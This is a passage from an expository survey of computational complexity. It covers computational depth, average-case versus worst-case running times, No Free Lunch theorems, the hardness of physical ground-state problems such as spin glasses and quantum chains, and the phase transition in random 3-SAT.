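The constant weakens this result in practice. If the shortest program for a SAT solver is 100,000 bits long and its worst-case time is $2^n$, the theorem guarantees that the slowest input adds about $2^{n-100{,}000}$ steps to the average, which is less than one step for any formula shorter than 100,000 bits. Li and Vitanyi note that the gap between average and worst case depends on how compactly one can describe the slow inputs.

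They also argue that the universal average is a better guide to practice than the uniform one, because a string drawn from a computable distribution $P$ usually has a similar probability under $m$. That conclusion doesn't follow for running times. The inequality above limits the average time under $P$ to a constant times the average under $m$. But the average under $m$ is the worst-case time, which no average can exceed, so this limit adds no information. Quicksort, for example, is fast on random lists, which follow a computable distribution, even though its average time under $m$ is its worst-case time.

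A better defense of the structure argument is that nobody would come across $x_n$. Its description is short, but following it means running $A$ on all $2^n$ inputs, which for $n = 100$ is about $10^{30}$ runs. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that the universal distribution may not be samplable. Li and Vitanyi themselves ended by asking whether a distribution that a fast program can compute would have a similar effect on fast algorithms.

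### Computational depth

The natural fix is to require a recipe that is both short and fast. As in the previous section, $K^t(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps, where $t$ depends on the length of $x$. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) gives a simple sampler for strings with such recipes. The sampler picks a length $n$ and a program length $j \leq n$ at random, flips coins to write a program of $j$ bits, runs it for $t$ steps and outputs the result if it has length $n$. Each string $x$ of length $n$ comes out with probability at least about $2^{-K^t(x)}/n^3$. Bounded processes can therefore easily produce strings with short, fast recipes.

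Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, measure how much a time limit adds to the shortest description:

$$\text{depth}^t(x) = K^t(x) - K(x)$$

They based this on logical depth, an older idea from the physicist Charles Bennett. Logical depth fixes the number of extra bits, $s$, instead of the time. It is the least time in which some program at most $s$ bits longer than the shortest one can print $x$. The two measures are closely related. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) explains that if a time limit adds $b$ bits to the description, programs that finish within the limit account for only about a fraction $2^{-b}$ of the probability that random programs print $x$.

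Simple strings that can be generated quickly are shallow. For example, the shortest program for a thousand zeros is already fast, so a time limit doesn't require a longer one. Random strings are also shallow, because their shortest program contains the string itself and copies it out, which takes almost no time. *Polynomial Depth, Highness and Lowness for E* (2016) notes that both kinds of string count as shallow under most definitions of depth.

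A deep string has a short description that takes very long to carry out. To show that such strings exist, Antunes and colleagues consider the strings of length $n$ that no program of $n-2$ bits or fewer prints within $2^n$ steps. More than half of all strings of length $n$ qualify, because there are fewer than $2^{n-1}$ such programs. They list the qualifying strings in alphabetical order and take the first $2^{n/2}$. Each of these can be described by its position in the list, which takes about $n/2$ bits, but a program that prints it within the time limit needs at least $n-1$ bits. Its depth is therefore about $n/2$. For $n = 1000$ this gives $2^{500}$ deep strings, which are a fraction $2^{-500}$ of all strings of that length.

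### Running time and depth

Antunes and Fortnow (2009), in *Worst-Case Running Times for Average-Case Algorithms*, proved under a hypothesis that two properties of an algorithm are equivalent. One is that the algorithm is polynomial on average, in Levin's sense, under every samplable distribution. The other is that for every polynomial $p$, its running time on every single input $x$ is at most

$$2^{O(K^p(x) - K(x) + \log |x|)}$$

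where $|x|$ is the length of $x$. The term $\log |x|$ allows a polynomial amount of time, and the depth of $x$ then multiplies it. If the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1, a depth of 20 bits would allow a further factor of about a million.

The core of the proof is a cancellation. Give each string the weight $2^{-K^t(x)}$, and suppose that an algorithm takes $2^{\text{depth}^t(x)}$ steps on it. The average time is

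$$\sum_x 2^{K^t(x)-K(x)} \cdot 2^{-K^t(x)} = \sum_x 2^{-K(x)} \leq 1$$

Deep inputs take long, but they are rare enough to keep the average running time low. Conversely, only a few inputs of one length can share the same $K^t$ and about the same long running time, because otherwise the average would be too large. A program can therefore pick out any such input $x$ by its place in a short list, so $K(x)$ is small and the depth is large.

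Antunes and Fortnow need their hypothesis to extend the argument from this one distribution to all samplable ones. They replace random choices with pseudorandom ones to show that every string a fast sampler often outputs has a short, fast program. The 2009 version assumes, roughly, that some problems solvable in exponential time need more than subexponential memory at every large enough input length. The 2005 version assumes that some such problems have no circuits of subexponential size, even with special gates that answer certain questions beyond NP. Most complexity theorists find such assumptions plausible, but nobody has proved them. *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) removes the hypothesis by changing the measure, so that programs may read a public random string that doesn't count toward their length. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov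 Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) surveys this and related measures.

A recent proof by Goldberg and colleagues for the polynomial hierarchy, PH, makes it easier to see why depth should limit the search for a solution. Suppose PH is easy on average. Then if an instance $x$ has a solution, some fast program prints one when given $x$, and this program is at most about as long as $x$ is deep. An algorithm can try all programs up to that length, about $2^{\text{depth}}$ of them, and check what each one prints. (Their version of depth allows programs to flip coins and to call a subroutine for PH.)

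Neither a short description nor a fast recipe is enough to make an instance easy. For problems that are already easy under every samplable distribution, as in Heuristica, the theorem implies that shallow instances are easy. In a world with one-way functions, shallow instances can be hard. The product of two random primes of $n/2$ bits each is presumably hard to factor, yet it is shallow, because its shortest description takes about $n$ bits and a fast program can copy the number out. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) calls inputs that start a long computation "ambitious" and points out that they may be shallow or even random.

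### Products of long histories

Bennett wanted a measure of the complexity of living things on which neither a crystal nor a gas would score high. He took the shortest program that prints an object as the object's most plausible explanation, and that program's running time as the length of the object's most plausible history. An object is deep if this time is long. His slow growth law, which he proved, is that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

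In his view, even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a long history. Copying it or adding random digits barely changes its depth. A long history doesn't guarantee depth, though. The sun is old, but its turbulence soon wipes out nearly all details of its past, such as where its sunspots were. The solid earth preserves more of its past.

If genomes are deep, Antunes and Fortnow's bound permits exponential running times on them, even if every samplable distribution is easy. That would weaken Hassabis's inference that living things are learnable because a long process of selection shaped them, since a short history would support his conclusion better than a long one.

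The objection is limited because the bound is only an upper limit, and deep instances may still be easy. For example, the standard algorithm for 2-SAT is fast on any formula, whatever process produced it. Depth also depends on the time limit. If the limit is long enough to replay the whole of evolution, then on Bennett's assumption genomes are shallow, and they may be deep only under a much shorter limit, such as a week. Nobody has measured the depth of a genome, and an exact measurement is impossible because no algorithm computes $K(x)$. Bennett adds that a proof can establish that an object is deep, with exponential effort, but never that it is shallow.

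### No Free Lunch

Wolpert and Macready's No Free Lunch theorem of 1997 often comes up in arguments about structure. It concerns methods that search for a good point by evaluating an unknown function one point at a time. Any two such methods that never evaluate the same point twice perform equally well on average over all functions from a given finite set of points to a given finite set of values.

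For example, suppose three points each have value 0 or 1, and the aim is to find a 1. There are eight possible functions. A method that tries the points one at a time finds a 1 on the first try for four of these functions, on the second for two, and on the third for one, while the last function has no 1. These counts are the same for every order of trying the points, even if the method chooses each point based on the values seen so far, because those values carry no information about the others.

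Wolpert published a similar theorem about learning from examples in 1996. Averaged over all ways of labelling a set of items with two labels, every learning method gets 50% of the unseen labels right.

Both results require averaging over all functions with equal weight. If a method does better than blind guessing on the functions that arise in the world, those functions can't be a uniform sample of all possible functions. In this sense, success requires structure. But the theorem gives no reason to think the departure from uniformity is large, or that it helps any particular method.

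For SAT, the requirement is also too weak to separate easy formulas from hard ones. A formula with 100 variables defines a function that marks each of the $2^{100}$ assignments as satisfying or not. There are $2^{2^{100}}$ such functions, and formulas that fit on a one-terabyte disk can express fewer than $2^{10^{13}}$ of them. Every formula small enough to store therefore defines one of a tiny, highly structured minority of these functions, even if it encodes breaking a cipher. The theorem also covers only methods that learn about a function by evaluating it, whereas a SAT solver reads the clauses.

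Some researchers reply to the theorem by replacing the uniform average with a more realistic one. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) argues for weighting functions by $m$, which favours simple functions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) develops the same idea for learning and tests whether real data are simple.

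They first prove their own No Free Lunch theorem. If the labels of $n$ items are random, then with high probability no classifier described by a $k$-bit program beats guessing by much more than $k/n$ bits per label. For example, a million-bit classifier trained on 100 million random labels beats guessing by at most about 0.01 bits per label.

Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues did this by storing a trained network and the information needed to correct its predictions. For two standard collections of labelled images and most of the tables of data they tried, this took far less space than listing the labels. They also rearranged tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into the shape of images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still generalized, although these data have no spatial pattern. In another experiment, the language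 model GPT-3 assigned exponentially higher probability to number sequences with short formulas. Language models with random, untrained weights also assigned higher probability to simple sequences, so training can't be the only cause.

This is good evidence for step 2 of the structure argument, at least for the datasets that machine-learning researchers collect. It is weaker evidence for step 3. Goldblum and colleagues write that learning is possible on compressible datasets, which is true if the learner has enough time. Weighting by $m$ reduces the number of examples a learner needs, but by Li and Vitanyi's theorem it doesn't reduce an algorithm's average time below the order of its worst case.

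A rule with a short description and a fast recipe may take little data to learn but far too much computation. Suppose a cipher with a 256-bit key assigns a label, 0 or 1, to each item in a list. The labels have a description only slightly longer than the key, and a fast program prints them. A learner with unlimited time could find the right key from only a few hundred labels by trying all $2^{256}$ keys. But if the cipher is as secure as its designers hope, no fast learner will predict the next label noticeably better than a coin flip, however many labels it sees.

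## What locality, symmetry and energy gaps prove about physical problems

The laws of physics restrict the world in more specific ways than just giving it a short description. Particles interact mostly with their neighbours, the same laws hold everywhere, and the basic equations are fairly simple polynomials. Theorists have worked out how some of these restrictions affect two tasks: representing the patterns in physical data, and finding a system's ground state, its configuration of lowest energy.

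### Why small networks can represent physical data

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) ask how neural networks can be so small and still work. A network that computes a typical yes-or-no function of $n$ binary inputs takes at least $2^n$ bits to describe, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe when $n$ is above 260. Yet networks with a few million parameters can tell cats from dogs in greyscale photographs with a million pixels, each with 256 possible values.

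Their explanation concerns the probability $p(x|y)$ that a cause $y$, such as "cat" or "iron", produces the data $x$. They take its negative logarithm,

$$H_y(x) = -\ln p(x|y)$$

which corresponds to what physicists call the Hamiltonian, a system's energy as a function of its state. A network that can compute $H_y(x)$ for each possible cause needs only one more standard layer to work out how probable each cause is, given the data. The puzzle then becomes how many numbers it takes to specify $H$.

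Lin and colleagues write $H$ as a polynomial in the components of $x$ and list reasons why most of its coefficients should vanish. The Hamiltonians of physics typically have degree 2 to 4. Because of locality, only terms that combine neighbouring variables remain. Symmetry makes many of the remaining coefficients equal. Their example is a microphone that records the air pressure at $n$ successive moments:

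| Assumptions about $H$ | Coefficients | For $n = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 2 | $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ | 501,501 |
| Degree 2, only neighbouring moments interact | $2n$ | 2,000 |
| Degree 2, neighbours only, same rule at all times | 3 | 3 |

The $2n$ coefficients belong to one constant term, $n$ squares and $n-1$ products of neighbours. This count leaves out the linear terms, which vanish if the microphone records deviations from the average pressure. Locality alone cuts the number of coefficients by a factor of about 250.

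Lin and colleagues also point out that physical data often come from a hierarchy, a chain of simple steps. About ten cosmological parameters determine the density fluctuations of the early universe, these determine the pattern of microwave radiation in the sky, and a satellite records the pattern as about $10^{12}$ numbers. Each step takes few parameters to specify, so the whole chain does too. They prove that the best inference about the original cause can work back along the chain one step at a time, losing only the information that the chain itself destroyed.

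A deep network can copy this arrangement, with some layers for each step, and its depth may be essential. A network with a single hidden layer provably needs $2^n$ neurons to multiply $n$ numbers to arbitrary accuracy, while a deep one needs about $4n$. For 32 numbers, that is about 4.3 billion neurons compared with 128.

These theorems are about what networks can express and how large they have to be. Applying them to real data means assuming that the data have a simple $H$, which Lin and colleagues say has to be checked case by case. If a simple process produces the data but some of its variables go unrecorded, the distribution of the recorded variables is usually complicated.

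The argument from hierarchy has another gap, which matters more for the structure argument. The theorem shows that each step has a function that undoes it, but not that this function is quick to compute. Multiplying two primes, for example, is a single step that is presumably hard to undo. Lin and colleagues mention cryptography, but only as a source of random-looking data.

They also don't address learnability, the question of how quickly a network finds good parameters. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that this is the question of real interest, because knowing that a small set of useful functions exists doesn't explain how training finds them.

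### Frustrated magnets

A simple $H$ can also be very hard to minimize. The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom on a lattice has a spin $s_i$ that is either $+1$ (up) or $-1$ (down). The energy is

$$E = -\sum J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. If $J_{ij}$ is positive, the pair has lower energy when its spins agree, and if it is negative, when they differ. This energy has degree 2 and is perfectly local, so it meets two of the conditions in the table above.

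If every $J_{ij}$ is positive, the ground state has all spins pointing the same way. With mixed signs the interactions may conflict. Suppose three spins form a triangle and every $J_{ij}$ is $-1$:

```
          up
         /  \
        /    \
     down --- ?
```

Whichever way the third spin points, it agrees with one of its neighbours. Six of the eight possible arrangements have energy $-1$, and the two in which all spins agree have energy $+3$. No arrangement reaches $-3$, the energy if all three pairs were satisfied. Physicists call this frustration, and a spin glass is a magnetic material full of such conflicts. Every frustrated loop in a spin glass must contain at least one unsatisfied pair. It is difficult to choose which pairs to leave unsatisfied to minimise the energy, because each pair belongs to several loops.

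Finding the ground state of an Ising spin glass can be difficult without being NP-hard. In *On the computational complexity of Ising spin glass models*, Barahona (1982) proved that an algorithm can do it in polynomial time on a finite two-dimensional lattice, whatever the values of the couplings $J_{ij}$. He also proved that the problem is NP-hard on a three-dimensional lattice, and on a two-dimensional one in a magnetic field.

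*The stiffness exponent of two-dimensional Ising spin glasses for non-periodic boundary conditions* describes the method for the easy case. On a square lattice, every frustrated square has an odd number of unsatisfied pairs on its edges, and every other square has an even number. Drawing a short line across each unsatisfied pair, from the square on one side to the square on the other, therefore produces paths that connect the frustrated squares two by two. The energy equals a constant plus twice the total $|J_{ij}|$ that the paths cross, so finding the ground state means connecting the frustrated squares with paths that cross the smallest total. This is a matching problem, for which fast algorithms exist. Researchers have used them on lattices of $1800 \times 1800$ spins, which have about $10^{975{,}000}$ possible arrangements.

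The method requires a flat lattice. In three dimensions, as *Optimizing glassy p-spin models* (2010) explains, the boundaries between regions of spins are surfaces instead of loops, and pairing no longer works. A magnetic field acts like one additional spin linked to all the others, and that network can't be drawn on paper without crossing lines. The same paper proves that the problem is NP-hard even on a flat lattice if each energy term multiplies three spins instead of two, although degree 3 is still low by the standards of Lin and colleagues.

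*3D Ising Model* extends the division to the partition function, a sum over all arrangements that physicists use to calculate a material's properties at a given temperature. Fast algorithms compute it for every planar crystal lattice, but the problem is NP-complete for every non-planar one.

So neither frustration nor locality alone determines whether the Ising problem is hard. Moore points out in *Computational complexity in physics* that adding a second layer of spins makes the flat problem NP-complete, although it presumably doesn't change the material's bulk properties. He therefore doubts that worst-case complexity follows physical behaviour closely, since physicists care about averages over large samples.

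His doubt supports the structure argument, because a typical three-dimensional spin glass may be much easier than the worst one. *Frustrated Systems*, a review of ground-state calculations, reports that some algorithms find exact ground states of fairly large NP-hard systems in reasonable time, although nobody has a polynomial bound on their running time.

### Quantum chains and the energy gap

Quantum systems are harder to describe. The state of $n$ quantum particles, each with $d$ basic states, takes $d^n$ numbers to write down. The Hamiltonian is a $d^n \times d^n$ matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is the ground-state energy. If only neighbours interact, this matrix is a sum of terms that each involve a few particles, so it has a compact description.

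The simplest arrangement is a line, and the classical problem on a line is easy. *The power of quantum systems on a line* (Aharonov, Gottesman and colleagues, 2007) describes how to solve it by cutting the line in the middle, trying all values of the two variables next to the cut, and solving the halves separately for each pair of values. If a variable has $r$ possible values, this turns one problem into $2r^2$ problems of half the size. Repeating it takes about $n^{\log_2(2r^2)}$ steps for $n$ variables, which is $n^3$ when $r = 2$.

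The class QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, describes how hard the quantum line is. It contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof in the form of a quantum state that a quantum computer can check quickly, with a tiny chance of error. For example, the proof that a system's ground-state energy is below some value is the ground state, because a quantum computer can measure its energy. QMA contains NP, and theorists expect that even quantum computers can't quickly solve the hardest problems in QMA, which are called QMA-complete.

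Aharonov and colleagues proved that approximating the ground-state energy of a line of particles with 12 states each is QMA-complete when the allowed error shrinks polynomially with the line's length. *Local Hamiltonians in Quantum Computation* (2008) lowered the number of states to 11, and *The Local Hamiltonian problem on a line with eight states is QMA-complete* (2013) lowered it to eight. In the proof by Aharonov and colleagues, the ground state combines all the stages of a quantum computation. Time acts as a second dimension, so the quantum line behaves like a two-dimensional classical grid, on which such problems are NP-complete.

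Physicists, meanwhile, had been calculating ground states of quantum lines since the early 1990s with a heuristic called the density matrix renormalization group, which worked very well. Landau, Vazirani and Vidick (2013), in *A polynomial-time algorithm for the ground state of 1D gapped local Hamiltonians*, set out to reconcile this success with the hardness theorem. They added one condition, a constant energy gap. The gap $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the lowest energy and the next lowest, and it is constant if it doesn't shrink as the line gets longer. Their algorithm then finds a state that matches the ground state up to an error $\eta$ in time

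$$n^{c}\cdot \text{poly}(n/\eta), \qquad c = 2^{O(\log^3 d/\varepsilon)}$$

Here $\text{poly}$ stands for some polynomial. For a fixed gap this is polynomial in $n$, but the exponent $c$ grows very quickly as the gap shrinks. If the bound is tight, halving the gap squares the exponent, for example turning $n^5$ into $n^{25}$.

The gap helps because it limits entanglement, the quantum correlation between the two sides of any cut through the line. A ground state with little entanglement has a good approximation in the form of a matrix product state, which is a chain of small tables, one for each particle. The algorithm builds such a state from left to right:

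1. It keeps a small set of candidate states for the particles so far, which can be combined into the left part of a state close to the ground state.
2. It adds the next particle, which multiplies the size of the set by $d$.
3. It goes through a polynomial number of possible conditions at the cut. Once the condition is fixed, the two sides no longer affect each other, so the algorithm can solve the left side alone and keep only a few states.
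4. It shortens the description of each state it kept.
5. It applies an operation that suppresses the higher-energy parts of these states, which repairs the errors from steps 3 and 4.

Without step 3, the set would grow to $d^n$ states. The gap ensures that a short list of conditions is enough.

The earlier point that short descriptions don't make instances easy also applies to ground states. A short description puts the problem in NP, because a computer can check a proposed matrix product state efficiently. But *Local Hamiltonians in Quantum Computation* cites a proof by Schuch, Cirac and Verstraete that finding the ground state is NP-hard even for lines whose ground states are known to be matrix product states with tables of constant size.

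*A polynomial-time algorithm for the ground state of one-dimensional gapped Hamiltonians* (2014) argues that the algorithm by Landau and colleagues may take exponential time unless the ground state nearly minimizes every local interaction at once. It gives a different, deterministic algorithm for all one-dimensional systems with an energy gap. If that is right, the gap must shrink with length in any family of one-dimensional systems for which finding the ground-state energy is QMA-complete, unless P equals QMA.

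### Symmetry without a gap

The hard lines of Aharonov and colleagues have a different interaction at each position because the interactions encode the steps of a computation. A crystal repeats the same interaction throughout, which might make its problems easier. Gottesman and Irani (2009) examined whether it does in *The Quantum and Classical Complexity of Translationally Invariant Tiling and Hamiltonian Problems*.

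Gottesman and Irani's classical example is a tiling problem in which the set of coloured tiles, the rules about which colours may be next to each other, and the corner tile are all fixed. The only input is a number $N$, and the question is whether the tiles can fill an $N \times N$ square. They found a set of tiles for which an algorithm that takes time polynomial in $N$ would make two much larger complexity classes equal, which theorists consider unlikely. They proved a similar result for the ground-state energy of a line of quantum particles in which every neighbouring pair interacts identically.

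Because the rules are fixed, only the size of the system, $N$, can encode an instance of the problem. In the tiling, the rules force the tiles into a pattern that records a count up to a number that depends on $N$. A second layer of the pattern represents a computation that takes the digits of this number as input, and the square can be filled only if the computation accepts. In the quantum line, a control particle does the counting by moving back and forth between the ends.

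In the table for the microphone, symmetry reduced the description of $H$ to three numbers. Gottesman and Irani's systems also have a description of constant size, but their ground states are hard to find. A stronger symmetry does help in the tiling problem, which is in P if the rules are also the same horizontally and vertically and don't distinguish left from right or up from down. If the rules can differ between the horizontal and vertical directions, the problem can stay hard even without those distinctions, for example when each pair of neighbouring tiles has a weight and the aim is to keep the total low.

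### Electrons in molecules and solids

Chemists and materials scientists mostly avoid the full quantum state and use density functional theory, which works with the density $\rho$ of the electrons. The ground-state energy is

$$E_0 = \min_{\rho}\{\text{tr}(V\rho) + F[\rho]\}$$

The first term is the energy of the electrons in the potential $V$, which comes from the atomic nuclei and any outside fields and differs between molecules. The functional $F$ is the energy of the electrons' motion and mutual repulsion, and it is the same for all systems. A fast program for $F$ would therefore work for every molecule and solid, which would make it an ideal case of the precomputation that Hassabis has in mind.

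Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, proved that a fast program for $F$ would put QMA in P. They used the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the points of a grid and repel each other when they share one. Finding the model's ground-state energy is QMA-complete when each point has its own magnetic field. A fast program for $F$ would let an ordinary computer find that energy quickly, because minimizing over $\rho$ is a well-behaved convex problem.

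The theorem applies when the allowed error shrinks polynomially as the number of electrons grows. Schuch and Verstraete stress that much lower accuracy is usually enough in practice and that density functional theory is very successful. The theorem excludes a fast general method for reaching high accuracy, but it does not exclude the "approximately optimal" answers that Hassabis counts as success.

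### Local minima

If a cooling material gets stuck in a local minimum above its ground state, physicists will observe that local minimum and want to predict it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local minima in quantum systems*, studied how hard such states are to find. They define a local minimum as a state whose energy doesn't fall under any small disturbance from cold surroundings, assuming the surroundings interact weakly with the system and keep no memory of it.

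"Local Minima in Quantum Systems" proves that a quantum computer can always find an approximate local minimum of a system's energy in polynomial time by imitating the cooling process. An ordinary computer can't do so in general, if quantum computers are more powerful than ordinary ones. The proof of this second claim uses two-dimensional systems whose ground states encode the result of any fast quantum computation. These systems have no local minima other than their ground states, so finding a local minimum gives the result of the computation.

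How hard it is to find a local minimum depends on the kind of disturbance allowed. If the only disturbances are short reversible quantum operations, nearly every random state counts as a local minimum, so finding one is trivial even for an ordinary computer.

These systems may be an exception to Hassabis's conjecture, which concerns classical learning algorithms. Cooling would bring such a system to its ground state quickly, but a classical program given only the list of interactions couldn't predict that state in reasonable time. The systems are artificial, however, and nobody has shown that similar ones occur in nature.

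### String vacua

String theory, a candidate for a unified theory of all particles and forces, seems to allow an enormous number of vacua, stable configurations that would each give a universe different physical laws. Each vacuum has its own cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space. In the natural units of quantum gravity, the observed value is about $10^{-120}$. If there are more than $10^{120}$ vacua and their values are spread out evenly, some vacuum probably comes this close to zero, but there are far too many to check one at a time.

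Denef and Douglas proved in *Computational complexity of the landscape I* that finding such a vacuum is NP-complete in the Bousso-Polchinski model, a simplified version of the theory. In this model, a vacuum is a list of whole numbers that each contribute to the energy, and the contributions have to cancel almost perfectly. This resembles the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Subset sum is easy for small numbers because an algorithm can tabulate every possible total, but with totals specified to 120 digits, the table would have about $10^{120}$ entries.

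Denef and Douglas expect the more refined models to be hard as well. But their proof covers the worst case over all versions of the model, and string theory might produce only a few of these. They add that NP-hardness doesn't necessarily make string theory untestable, since finding the ground states of spin glasses is also NP-hard and physicists can test the theory of spin glasses.

They also ask how the universe could have settled into a vacuum like ours within seconds of its early rapid expansion if such vacua are so hard to find. One answer is that the universe only had to end up in some vacuum, which is a forward problem, while physicists who want a vacuum that fits their measurements face the inverse problem. Denef and Douglas note that a large cosmological constant would have made our existence impossible, so observers would find a small one even if the process that produced it didn't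 select for small values.

### Whether real materials meet the conditions

Several of these problems have versions on both sides of the line between easy and hard, which makes it possible to say which restriction matters:

| Problem | Polynomial time if | Hard even if |
|---|---|---|
| Ground state of an Ising spin glass | the lattice is flat and there is no magnetic field | interactions are local and of degree 2 |
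| Ground state of a quantum line | the energy gap stays constant | interactions are local and identical everywhere |
| Tiling a square | the rules are the same in all directions | the rules are the same at every position |

Most materials don't satisfy the conditions in the middle column. Ordinary magnets are three-dimensional, and even a thin film with two layers of atoms falls outside Barahona's easy case. The algorithms for gapped systems apply to lines, so they don't cover a three-dimensional solid even if it has a gap. Metals have no gap. Aharonov and colleagues also noted that nobody had a complete account of which one-dimensional systems the physicists' heuristic works on. Simulations of real materials therefore succeed in many cases that these theorems don't cover.

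The hardness theorems don't clearly apply to real materials. Schuch and Verstraete's proof needs a magnetic field chosen independently at each point of the grid, and a repulsion between electrons that grows, relative to their hopping, with the size of the system. Gottesman and Irani designed their interactions for the proof and write that they have no technique for judging the complexity of a given interaction. Aharonov and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, some lines of particles take exponentially long to reach their ground states, but they could not identify one.

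Physicists often see quantum systems in their ground states in the laboratory. Chen and colleagues suggest that these cases may be easy because the systems' energy landscapes have no local minima other than the ground state. Whether typical materials have such landscapes is an open question.

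## Experiments on generated instances: random formulas and cryptographic keys

Real materials are awkward test cases for the structure argument because nobody can vary at will how hard a magnet's ground state is to find. Researchers can do something close to this with computer-generated instances, by changing one setting of the recipe that generates them and measuring how long solvers take. The most studied recipe is random 3-SAT, which is close to the physics of magnets. Zdeborová's *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) treats random formulas as spin glasses in which the variables are spins and the clauses are interactions. A formula is satisfiable if the system can avoid frustration.

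### Why NP-complete problems once looked easy on average

In 1979 Goldberg analysed how a search procedure now called DPLL, developed around 1960, performs on random formulas. The formulas have $m$ clauses over $n$ variables, and each clause includes each of the $2n$ possible literals with a fixed probability $p$. DPLL gives a variable a value, follows the forced consequences, and goes back to try the opposite value when it meets a contradiction. Cook and Mitchell (1997) report in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem* that Goldberg's results imply DPLL takes at most about $mn^2$ steps on average on these formulas. According to Zdeborová, some computer scientists in the 1980s came to think that all NP-complete problems were easy on average and that hard instances were difficult to find.

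Franco and Paull showed in 1983 that the formulas were easy because of how they were generated. When $n$ is large, a few random guesses almost always satisfy such a formula. For example, take 1,000 variables, 4,000 clauses and $p = 0.01$, so that a clause has 20 literals on average. Any assignment makes 1,000 of the 2,000 possible literals true. A clause fails only if it contains none of them, which happens with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. A single random guess therefore satisfies all 4,000 clauses about 84% of the time.

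Network colouring had a similar reputation, with earlier researchers reporting that it was "almost always easy" on random networks. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor explained that simple rules, without any search, shrink many random networks to almost nothing. For example, with three colours available, a node with fewer than three neighbours can always take a colour that none of them uses, so a program can delete it and colour it last. Cheeseman and colleagues had also built some networks by hand that were meant to be hard, and their rules reduced every one to a trivial case.

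### The peak near the threshold

Cheeseman and colleagues then generated random networks that their rules could not simplify, and varied the average number of links per node. A backtracking program quickly found a colouring when there were few links and quickly ruled one out when there were many. The amount of computation rose steeply in between, close to the point where the probability that a colouring exists drops to almost zero. For three colours, this happened at about 5.4 links per node.

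The researchers found the same pattern for Hamiltonian cycles, where a theorem predicts that cycles appear at about $\ln N + \ln \ln N$ links per node for $N$ nodes, or 6.1 links for 100 nodes. In the travelling salesman problem, every map has a shortest tour, so they could not track the probability that a solution exists. They varied the spread of the distances instead, and again found a sharp boundary in the amount of computation needed. The samples were small, with about 20 networks per setting for Hamiltonian cycles, and the researchers stopped runs that took too long, so their averages understate the peak.

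Cheeseman and colleagues could produce hard SAT formulas only by translating colouring problems. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque found a more direct way in 1992. Their recipe is now the standard one:

1. Choose three different variables at random from the $n$ available.
2. Negate each of them with probability 1/2 and join the three literals into a clause.
3. Repeat until there are $m$ clauses.

The experiments vary the ratio $c = m/n$ of clauses to variables. Cook and Mitchell summarize the results for formulas with 50 variables. When $c$ is below 3, DPLL solves most formulas very quickly. When $c$ is above 6, formulas are only moderately harder than at low ratios. In between, the median number of steps is much higher, and it peaks near the ratio at which about half the formulas are satisfiable. This easy-hard-easy pattern ended the belief that NP-complete problems are generally easy on average.

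Calabro, Impagliazzo and Paturi (2006) explain why random formulas are easy when they have either few clauses or many. A formula with few clauses has so many solutions that a program can set many variables arbitrarily, which effectively leaves fewer variables to solve for. In a formula with many clauses, setting a few variables forces the values of many others.

A short calculation gives a limit on where the threshold can be. A fixed assignment satisfies a random three-literal clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is

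$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{cn}$$

The average number of satisfying assignments shrinks to zero as $n$ grows if $c$ is above 5.19, so nearly all large formulas beyond that ratio are unsatisfiable. The real threshold is lower, because a minority of formulas with very many solutions raises the average. For $n = 50$ and $c = 4.27$, the average is about 470, although roughly half of such formulas have no satisfying assignment.

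Mitchell and his co-authors put the threshold at about 4.25. Zdeborová gives 4.267, a value that physicists calculated with methods from spin glass theory and that simulations support. By 2008, rigorous proofs had shown only that the threshold lies between 3.520 and 4.506.

Cheeseman and colleagues also hoped to use such transitions to distinguish NP-complete problems from easy ones, and they reported that 2-SAT had no phase boundary. Other researchers soon proved that random 2-SAT has a sharp threshold at one clause per variable, even though 2-SAT is easy on both sides of it. So a sudden loss of solutions does not by itself make a problem hard.

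### How much the curve depends on the solver

Formulas at high ratios are easy only compared with those at the peak. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that, at any fixed ratio above the threshold, DPLL almost always takes exponential time to show that a random formula is unsatisfiable. Their theorem covers every method whose steps amount to resolution, a rule that combines two clauses into a third. Cook and Mitchell cite measurements by Crawford and Auton, in which the work done by a refined version of DPLL on formulas with $n$ variables grew roughly as $2^{n/19.5}$ near the threshold and $2^{n/68}$ at higher ratios. For 400 variables, these expressions equal about 1.5 million and 60.

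Hardness also begins well before the threshold, at a place that depends on the program. Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues, in *Random 3-SAT*, held the ratio fixed and increased the number of variables, testing at least 100 formulas at each setting. Their three programs work in very different ways:

| Program | Method | Ratio at which median time becomes exponential |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP | DPLL that also records the causes of contradictions | about 3.8 |
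| CPLEX | commercial optimizer based on linear programming | about 3 |
| CUDD | builds a compact diagram of all solutions | between 0.1 and 0.5 |

CUDD's running time had no peak near 4.26. Coarfa and colleagues conclude that features of the threshold can't explain where instances become hard. Their method suits practical questions better than the original method because in applications the number of variables often grows while the ratio stays the same, as when a circuit checker searches for longer and longer sequences of steps leading to an error. Curves fitted to formulas of limited size can't prove exponential growth, but the differences between the three programs are large.

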